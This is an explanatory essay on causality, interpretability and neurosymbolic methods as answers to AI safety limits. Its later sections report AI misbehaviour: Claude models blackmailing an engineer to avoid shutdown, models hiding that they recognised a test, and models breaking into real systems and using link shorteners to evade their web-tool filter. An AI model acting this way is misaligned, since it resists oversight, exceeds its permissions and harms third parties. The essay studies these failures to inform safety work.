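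Later research has mostly confirmed their finding. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this kind still do not consistently beat ordinary training. Ensembles beat it by a large margin, including a low-compute version that averages a single network's weights from several points in its training. Vuong and colleagues suggest that methods which force different domains to look alike can discard information about the true cause along with the misleading features. They think an ensemble is more likely to keep that information because its members have learned different things. If so, the most reliable improvement comes from a general technique that uses no causal reasoning.

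### When people already know the causes

The methods so far try to make the network find stable features. With tabular data, people can sometimes choose the columns that cause the outcome and delete the rest. In theory, a model based on the outcome's direct causes will work as well under new conditions as under the old ones, provided the change doesn't alter the process that produces the outcome.

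In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome predict it better in new domains than models that use every column in the dataset. They classified each column by whether it influences the outcome, then compared the two kinds of model on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train models in some and test them in another. The models that used every column were more accurate in all 16 tasks, in both new and familiar domains.

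Part of the explanation is that effects of the outcome can be very informative. Suppose a model predicts a disease from its causes alone and is correct for 70% of patients in any hospital. A second model also uses a symptom and is correct for 90% of patients in its own hospital, but only 80% in a new one, where doctors record the symptom less carefully. Even there, it is 10 points more accurate than the causal model. The causal model would be more accurate only if the symptom became so misleading that the second model fell below 70%. Causal predictors protect against that worst case, but most real changes are milder.

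This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models lost just as much accuracy as the others when they moved to a new domain. According to the theory, they should have lost less. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers a reason. In several of the datasets, the relationship between the supposed causes and the outcome had changed, while some non-causal columns were stable. A university degree, for example, may raise incomes everywhere, but by different amounts in different states. On this view, the experiment does not refute the theory, because the theory's assumptions did not hold in these datasets.

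That correction is fair, and Nastl and Hardt also consider the assumptions unlikely to hold in data like theirs. But it does not help someone choose which columns to use, because they can only check whether a relationship has been stable in the places they have data from, not whether it will be stable in a new place.

The experiment measured the limit itself and compared the causal models with a strong alternative, so it is good evidence about tables of social and medical data. It is weaker evidence about cases where people expect a drastic change, such as the pneumonia classifier. The hospital token was nearly useless as a clue anywhere else, so deleting this misleading feature would clearly have helped.

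*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) makes the boundary between the two situations more precise. It considers a developer who has plenty of data from old conditions and a few labeled examples from the new ones. The developer knows something about the causes, but not enough to tell which features will stay reliable. For example, a skin cancer model could use only the causes of the disease, or the causes plus a symptom that may look different in the new patients. The developer trains a model for each possibility on the old data and uses the new examples to choose between them.

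For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the developer needs roughly this many new examples:

n ≈ ln(number of candidate models) / Δ

Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next best, and the formula leaves out constant factors. With two candidates, n is about 70 for a difference of 0.01 and about 700 for a difference of 0.001. No algorithm can reliably pick the better model with fewer examples than n. Causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot, because the differences between candidates are then large.

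Without causal knowledge, the number of new examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the acceptable extra error. In favorable cases, causal knowledge makes it proportional to the number of features alone. With 50 features and an acceptable extra error of 0.01, that is on the order of 50 examples instead of 5,000. The favorable cases require enough old data to train the candidates well, and at least one candidate that carries over to the new conditions.

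### When the causes have to be found

People usually don't know the causes in advance, so a program has to find them. Causal discovery algorithms look for patterns of dependence among a table's columns that only some arrangements of causes could produce. Nastl and Hardt tried several on their tasks, but the algorithms either failed to run or chose columns that predicted no better than the ones the researchers had picked by hand.

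*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* finds a similar gap between being given the right columns and having to find them from data. A variable's Markov boundary is the smallest set of other variables that makes the rest useless for predicting it. It usually consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Models restricted to the true boundary often predict much better than models that use every column, especially when there are many columns and few matter. But when an algorithm has to estimate the boundary from data, the resulting model rarely beats one that uses every column. One reason is that the algorithms are designed to recover the causal structure accurately, and some errors in that structure harm prediction much more than others.

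Symbolic models have the same problem. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin et al., 2023) studies programs that learn short rules like those in the mushroom example, such as "poisonous if it has white gills AND does not grow on wood". Doctors like such rules because they can read them. But the standard learning algorithm picks whichever conditions best separate the training examples, so a readable rule can still rely on a spurious correlation.

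Godon and colleagues' version also uses the environment that each example came from. Before it adds a condition to a rule, it takes the examples that the condition would rule out and tests whether their labels depend on the environment. For example, if mushrooms without white gills are poisonous equally often in two countries, the program may use "has white gills" as a condition. If mushrooms that grow on wood are poisonous much more often in one country than in the other, it rejects "does not grow on wood". In simulations the method worked as the theory predicted, and on real data it tended to find more true causes than the standard algorithm. The improvement came from the information about environments, which IRM also uses, and not from writing the model as rules.

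Images are harder still, because a photograph has no columns to choose from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pixels do not cause one another. The causes are things in the scene, such as the animal and the weather. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover these hidden variables and the relations between them from the raw data. A network that succeeded could represent a cow and a meadow as separate variables, so someone could ask what the picture would look like if the cow were on a beach.

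The main obstacle is that many sets of hidden variables fit the same images. A network that stores "animal" and "background" as two numbers could store their sum and difference instead and reproduce every photograph equally well. More photographs of the same kind would not show which pair is right. Researchers therefore have to add something, such as data from several environments, pairs of images that differ in one respect, or a restriction on how the hidden variables can combine. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result suggests how much may be needed, since in their linear case the number of environments had to exceed the number of changeable features.

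### Networks that answer causal questions

While the methods above use ideas about causes to improve predictions, a separate line of work trains networks to answer causal questions directly, such as how much a drug helps. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) describe this approach in *Causal Foundation Models*. Like TabPFN, these networks practice on artificial tables, which in this case list patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes. Because a program generates each table from a known causal process, it can calculate what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. That outcome, which no real table contains, can then serve as the correct answer in training. After practicing on many such tables, the network can estimate a treatment's effect from a real table without further training.

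Stith and colleagues report that these networks are much faster than traditional statistical methods and often more accurate. An analyst no longer has to choose, tune and train a separate estimator for each problem. As with TabPFN, people supply the causal knowledge through the artificial tables rather than through a symbolic component.

The estimates are still reliable only if their assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that the table records everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the kidney-stone data had not included the size of the stones, a causal foundation model could not have discovered that open surgery was better. The data also have to include patients of each kind under each treatment. If no patient with large stones had received the less invasive procedure, the table could not show how well it works for them. An analyst can use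 the table to check the second assumption but not the first. This limit follows from the causal hierarchy theorem, and training on artificial tables cannot remove it.

A language model could supply some of the missing knowledge from its training text, such as the fact that large stones are harder to treat. Two benchmarks from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, are meant to test whether models can also work out new causal conclusions.

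Each problem in Corr2Cause describes correlations between variables, and the task is to decide whether a causal claim follows. The variables are named only by letters that do not stand for anything, so knowledge of the world does not help. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, there are no hidden variables, and the claim is that C causes A. If C did cause A, then A and B would normally be correlated too, whether C caused B or B caused C. The only arrangement that fits is that A and B both cause C, so the claim is false.

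CLadder covers all three of Pearl's levels. Its questions describe which variables affect which, give some probabilities, and require a calculation like the kidney stone one. Some use invented words or relationships that contradict common sense, so a model that answers from memory will often be wrong. The scores published with the two benchmarks come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026.

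Once someone has written down the variables and assumptions, both kinds of question can be answered mechanically. A current language model can write a program to calculate the answer or call existing causal-inference software. This suits a hybrid system well because the software applies the rules exactly, but the software cannot check whether the model has described the situation correctly. If the model leaves out the size of the stones, the software will calculate the wrong answer without an error message.

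## How the three limits create safety risks

In the mid-1990s, a large health-care research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which weights each of a patient's characteristics and adds them up. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers still considered the networks too risky for real patients, because of a rule about asthma, and went ahead with logistic regression.

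### The asthma rule

One of the less accurate models was a list of learned rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their risk below that of other patients. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Following the rule would have meant treating patients with asthma at home, without the intensive care that had kept earlier patients alive.

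Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, while among those with asthma, 5% die after intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that puts the risk for asthma patients at 5% has learned correctly from the data. But the decision whether to treat an asthma patient at home depends on the probability of death given asthma and do(treat at home), which is 20%, and the records do not contain that figure.

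Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received intensive care too, so a model that treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse. Caruana (2022) adds in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers presumably want to predict outcomes under usual care.

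All three limits contributed to the danger. Reliance on correlation produced the asthma rule, though this problem was not unique to deep learning, since the logistic regression had learned the same pattern. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the rule, and hospitals could not ethically withhold care to collect the missing cases. The team rejected the neural networks because they were opaque. It knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from them, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home as well. In the logistic regression, the team could find the weight for asthma and change it.

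The worry about other patterns was justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one characteristic changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics. A fever above 41.5°C, for example, adds at least 1 point, which raises a risk of 10% to about 23%. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate exposed a different problem. It had no data at all between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the records gave a heart rate of 0 for every patient in the normal range.

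The readable model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, so in this case readability did not reduce accuracy. But a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms, far too many for a doctor to examine one by one. Doctors will also question a term only if it looks wrong to them. The asthma term looked wrong, but they might miss a false pattern that agreed with medical intuition.

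### Right skills, wrong goal

A spurious correlation can change what an AI agent pursues, and the agent takes actions itself, whereas a doctor can overrule a prediction about pneumonia. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

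The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had always led to the coin. The agent could therefore earn the reward by learning either "get the coin" or "go right", and going right seems to have been easier to learn. The same kind of ambiguity leads image classifiers to learn shortcuts.

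The team found similar behavior in three other games:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line as the target | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys that open chests, with a reward only for chests and twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless |

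The yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape and not color, which nothing in the training specified.

An agent that loses its skills under new conditions can cause accidents through incompetence. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization could be worse, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. Their agents were small and harmless, so the experiments demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in current systems.

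It can also be hard to work out which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, so a prediction based only on the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

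More varied training helps a great deal if developers know what to vary. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training in the changed levels without any information about reward. This method still requires access to the new conditions, and developers of a general-purpose agent cannot list all the conditions it will meet.

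### Alignment training that stays narrow

Developers of language models face a similar problem in alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." He is concerned that more capable models work in situations increasingly unlike their training.

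In fictional tests, Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, while the tests gave the model tools, such as access to email, and let it act. In situations this training did not cover, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Misaligned behavior was more frequent when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

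Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas, along with several alternatives. They then measured how often the model took a harmful action in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
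| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| Almost three times as much of that data | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the training on advice did better in a broader automated audit. It was also 28 times as efficient, although it never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on the audit's measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore harm safety, because it removes the warning sign but leaves much of the problem.

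Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chat training. The tools were useless for all of the tasks, yet the model improved faster on the tests. This resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, because it breaks the link between good behavior and one particular setting. The parallel is inexact because the researchers think the original training left a gap rather than taught a wrong goal.

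Examples of good behavior can fit more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because each had been trained on a different description of intended behavior beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of underspecification in image classifiers, but here the developers used it to steer which values the models learned.

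Some evidence is more optimistic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so developers knew what to look for. The problem was still open in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

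### How many clean tests a rare disaster requires

If training cannot guarantee good behavior, developers can test for bad behavior before release. This works for common failures, but finding rare ones takes an enormous number of tests.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

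(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests, which at one per minute would last almost six years. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a system used 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

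The rule applies to any system that people can only test from outside, including a symbolic one. It holds only if the tests are independent and come from the conditions of use, which is harder to achieve than a large number of tests. Running 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each does not give three million independent tests, because runs of the same scenario have so much in common. Tests from other conditions can miss failures. The agent would have looked perfect on three million CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and data from three million more patients under the usual care would have supported the asthma rule.

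Language models add a new difficulty because they can often detect when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because the model detected that it was being tested and took the most ethical action. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal for being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%, which more tests of the original kind would not have revealed.

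Developers can search for failures more efficiently by building the situations they fear most, as Kutasov and colleagues did with blackmail. Such tests find faults that random sampling would miss, but they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, because the cases are not a random sample of how the system is used.

During security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models practiced hacking, a setup mistake connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access found three such incidents. That scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet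 access, and found no other incidents as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a general failure rate, because the smaller set came from tests that asked the model to hack, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to break into anything. When a failure is rare, choosing the right cases to count can matter more than adding millions of others.

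### Why inspection cannot yet replace testing

Engineers usually check a design by calculation as well as by testing. They can calculate from a bridge's design how much load it can carry, without driving every possible combination of trucks across it. A readable model allows a similar check. A doctor who sees the asthma term can reject it before any patient is sent home. Reading the term covers every patient with asthma, not only those in a test sample.

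To rule out a disaster by inspecting a large neural network, inspectors would have to show that no input could make it take a harmful action. Current methods can find some problems but cannot show that none remain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which uses two copies of a language model. One turns the target model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

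In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. Developers can use such findings to decide which test results to distrust. But the tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings with other methods. The tool also helped AI investigators study a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, although similar tools did not help when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on naturally occurring faults.

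Meanwhile, models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams have both moved away from trying to explain a whole network and toward more immediate problems, such as catching misbehavior and finding its causes. That is probably a sensible use of their time, but a guarantee based on inspecting a network would require complete understanding, and two of the leading teams are no longer concentrating on that. Other researchers hope to get guarantees from mathematical proof instead.

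### The institutional case for hybrids

In 2025, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on machine learning in safety-critical applications, where a failure could injure people or damage the environment. The report's central point, as Carchidi (2026) summarizes it in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, is that until machine learning meets the standard for such applications, its most capable forms will not match the great engineering achievements of the 20th century, such as airplanes, cars and nuclear technology.

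In a report for the New Lines Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, Carchidi argues that large models still lack performance guarantees despite rising benchmark scores. A guarantee would have to cover both accuracy and consistency (the same input always produces the same output). One of the report's examples is a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals failed and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Carchidi also complains that companies have left their customers to work around the models' faults.

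The report recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in safety-critical neurosymbolic AI over five years. It also proposes a research institute for one application, at an initial cost of $80 million to $100 million, and a working group to develop ways to evaluate neurosymbolic systems. The working group seems especially worthwhile because Chiatti and colleagues could not offer any metrics for comparing hybrids.

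The argument is stronger on the need for guarantees than on whether hybrids can provide them. Consistency alone is not worth much, since the asthma rule gave the same wrong advice every time. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that compared a hybrid with ordinary neural networks at identifying aircraft in overhead images. On one dataset, the hybrid was right 89.7% of the time and the neural network 92.1%, so the hybrid made about 30% more errors. But people could trace the hybrid's wrong answers to the particular attribute of the aircraft that it had misread. This makes faults easier to repair but does not guarantee correct answers.

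### Objections to the safety argument

Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that doctors should judge an opaque system by careful tests of its accuracy and reliability. He also argued that demanding an explanation could mean giving up a more accurate tool.

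This is a good argument for systems with one fixed task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, but a much weaker one for general-purpose agents. A drug has a fixed composition and an approved use, while an agent gets requests that nobody tested, and its developer may replace the model within months. Trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies from it, a death rate of one in 1,000 is still plausible by the rule of three, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. A trial can also endanger its patients, and for that reason the pneumonia project's team kept the neural networks out of the trial it planned.

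Another objection is that fixing two of the limits, reliance on correlation and data needs, could make a dangerous system more dangerous. A CoinRun agent that wrongly heads for the end of the level would get there more reliably with a better causal model of enemies and obstacles. Richens and Everitt's theorem links causal knowledge to robust performance on whatever goal an agent has, whether or not that goal is good. Better data efficiency could likewise let a model learn a harmful skill from the few examples that remain after developers filter its training data. It could also help developers teach good behavior from fewer examples, so its effect on safety depends on what they use it for. The objection applies less to interpretability, which mainly gives people knowledge they can use to check a system.

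The incidents of 2026 raise a further doubt, because the models involved were often too resourceful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
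- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

Anthropic says that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Some of them involved US government websites.

The three limits partly explain why Claude used a link shortener to evade a filter. It may have learned to get past obstacles in training tasks where doing so was harmless, then kept doing it where it was harmful. Opacity makes such explanations hard to confirm, and Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But using a link shortener this way takes a fairly good grasp of cause and effect, so a better causal model might not have prevented it.

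Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the summer's break-ins to causes beyond the three limits: a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model could have that willingness even if it learned from little data and people could read every step of its reasoning. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet was a much simpler remedy for the break-ins in the misconfigured tests.

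## Networks that predict through named concepts

Doctors could question the asthma rule because one term in the model was called "asthma". An image network has no such terms, since its inputs are pixels. Some researchers build networks that first predict named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red light", and then use those to predict the answer. If the concepts mean what their names suggest, people can check and correct the intermediate step.

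### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into a score for each concept. The second part, f, receives only those scores and produces the answer:

answer = f(g(x))

Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. One option is to train both parts jointly:

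loss = error in the answer + λ · (total error in the concepts)

Here λ sets how much the concepts count. Another option is to train the parts independently, with f learning from the true concept labels.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with a network that graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists use. They also tried it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colors. For a third test, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and a different kind in the test.

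| Model | Arthritis grade, root-mean-square error | Wrong species | Wrong species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The last column is evidence about reliance on correlation. Many species have black wings, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor clue to the concept. The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half of the birds, and Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose.

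The X-ray results also give some evidence that bottleneck models can need fewer training images. One trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. But each X-ray came with ten extra labels from a radiologist, which partly offset the reduction in images. On the bird images, the bottleneck model had at most a slight advantage, and only when data were scarce.

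The main attraction is that people can correct the concepts. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, which assumes that experts never make mistakes. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A large gain on the birds required more corrections.

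Correcting a concept is an intervention on the model rather than the patient, so setting "swelling" to zero may lower the predicted grade even if reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Correcting the concept scores to their true values made the grades slightly worse in one model whose training had given the concepts too little weight. The model's second part had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the named concepts.

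### Extra information in the scores

Researchers call this problem *leakage*. A concept score leaks if it carries information about the answer that the concept's true value does not.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used an extreme case to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name. They took a set of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s and trained a network to score each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value was always "no", so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

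This is possible because the scores are graded rather than yes or no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.02 where the 0 scores 0.001. These small differences contain a good deal of information about the image, and the second network learned to use them.

Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two concepts therefore reached an AUC of only 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number. The model's weights would therefore have been a misleading guide to the importance of each concept.

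Mahinpei and colleagues tested several remedies for leakage. Training the concept network separately did not prevent it, as the digit experiment shows. Adding spare units for missing concepts or making the concepts uncorrelated did not prevent it either. Even concepts rounded to yes or no can together carry more information than their names suggest.

Leakage is also hard to measure, because a model can score low simply by not using its concepts to predict the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this score to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, while a design called ECBM scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

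*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so they no longer match, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts well, its accuracy must come from something other than the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while another model that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid leakage by replacing the concept scores with a written caption, from which a separately trained text classifier predicts the label.

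Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a bottleneck that avoided leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a version with 500 extra unlabeled units identified 73.3%. The second version's training penalized wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values, so its last step learned to use the concepts. It predicted the concepts about as accurately, and correcting them still helped. For a typical species, about four of the five most heavily weighted units were the same as in the model without leakage.

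This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections. It is less reassuring for someone looking for a hidden fault, because the 26-point gain came from information not tied to any named concept. The 500 unlabeled units could carry a spurious correlation with the background as easily as the shape of a beak. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that such shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general, which is true, but catching them is one reason to use named concepts.

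### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Nobody can write down by hand all the concepts relevant to a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs generated them automatically in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens with those concepts.

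They then trained Steerling-8B, a model that learns by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, a concept layer breaks down each possible token's score into an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output without retraining.

The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results weaken the objection, raised against Rudin's argument, that readable models cannot handle open-ended language.

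But the exact sum describes only the model's last step. Ordinary transformer layers calculate the concept scores, and they are as hard to read as those in any other language model. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and pass more of each prediction through them. Those measures do not show whether people who see the concepts can predict what the model will do or find a fault in it. Leakage can also occur even when the model predicts the concepts accurately.

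### Putting logic in the last step

People often know the rule that connects the concepts to the answer. A program can then apply it, as in the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, and only the concept network needs training. DeepProbLog, a programming language that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with logical rules in this way. Its best-known test is adding two handwritten digits.

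Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general formula behind this kind of system. For rules that assign one answer to every combination of concepts, it amounts to:

P(answer) = Σ P(c), over every combination of concepts c that gives that answer

Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second image a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6.

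| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Training needs only the correct sum, without labels for the digits. If the sum is 13, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. Of the four pairs, only 8 and 5 add up to 13, so the first image must be an 8 and the second a 5. The network calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each digit, and the slope of the loss for each raw score is:

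slope = probability before the sum is known − probability after it is known

For the first image, the slope is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the 8 and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the 3. For the second, it is only −0.2 for the 5 and 0.2 for the 6. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so it makes the largest corrections to the first image's scores, where the mistake was. This image had no label identifying it as an 8, so the correction came from the error in the sum, through the rule of addition.

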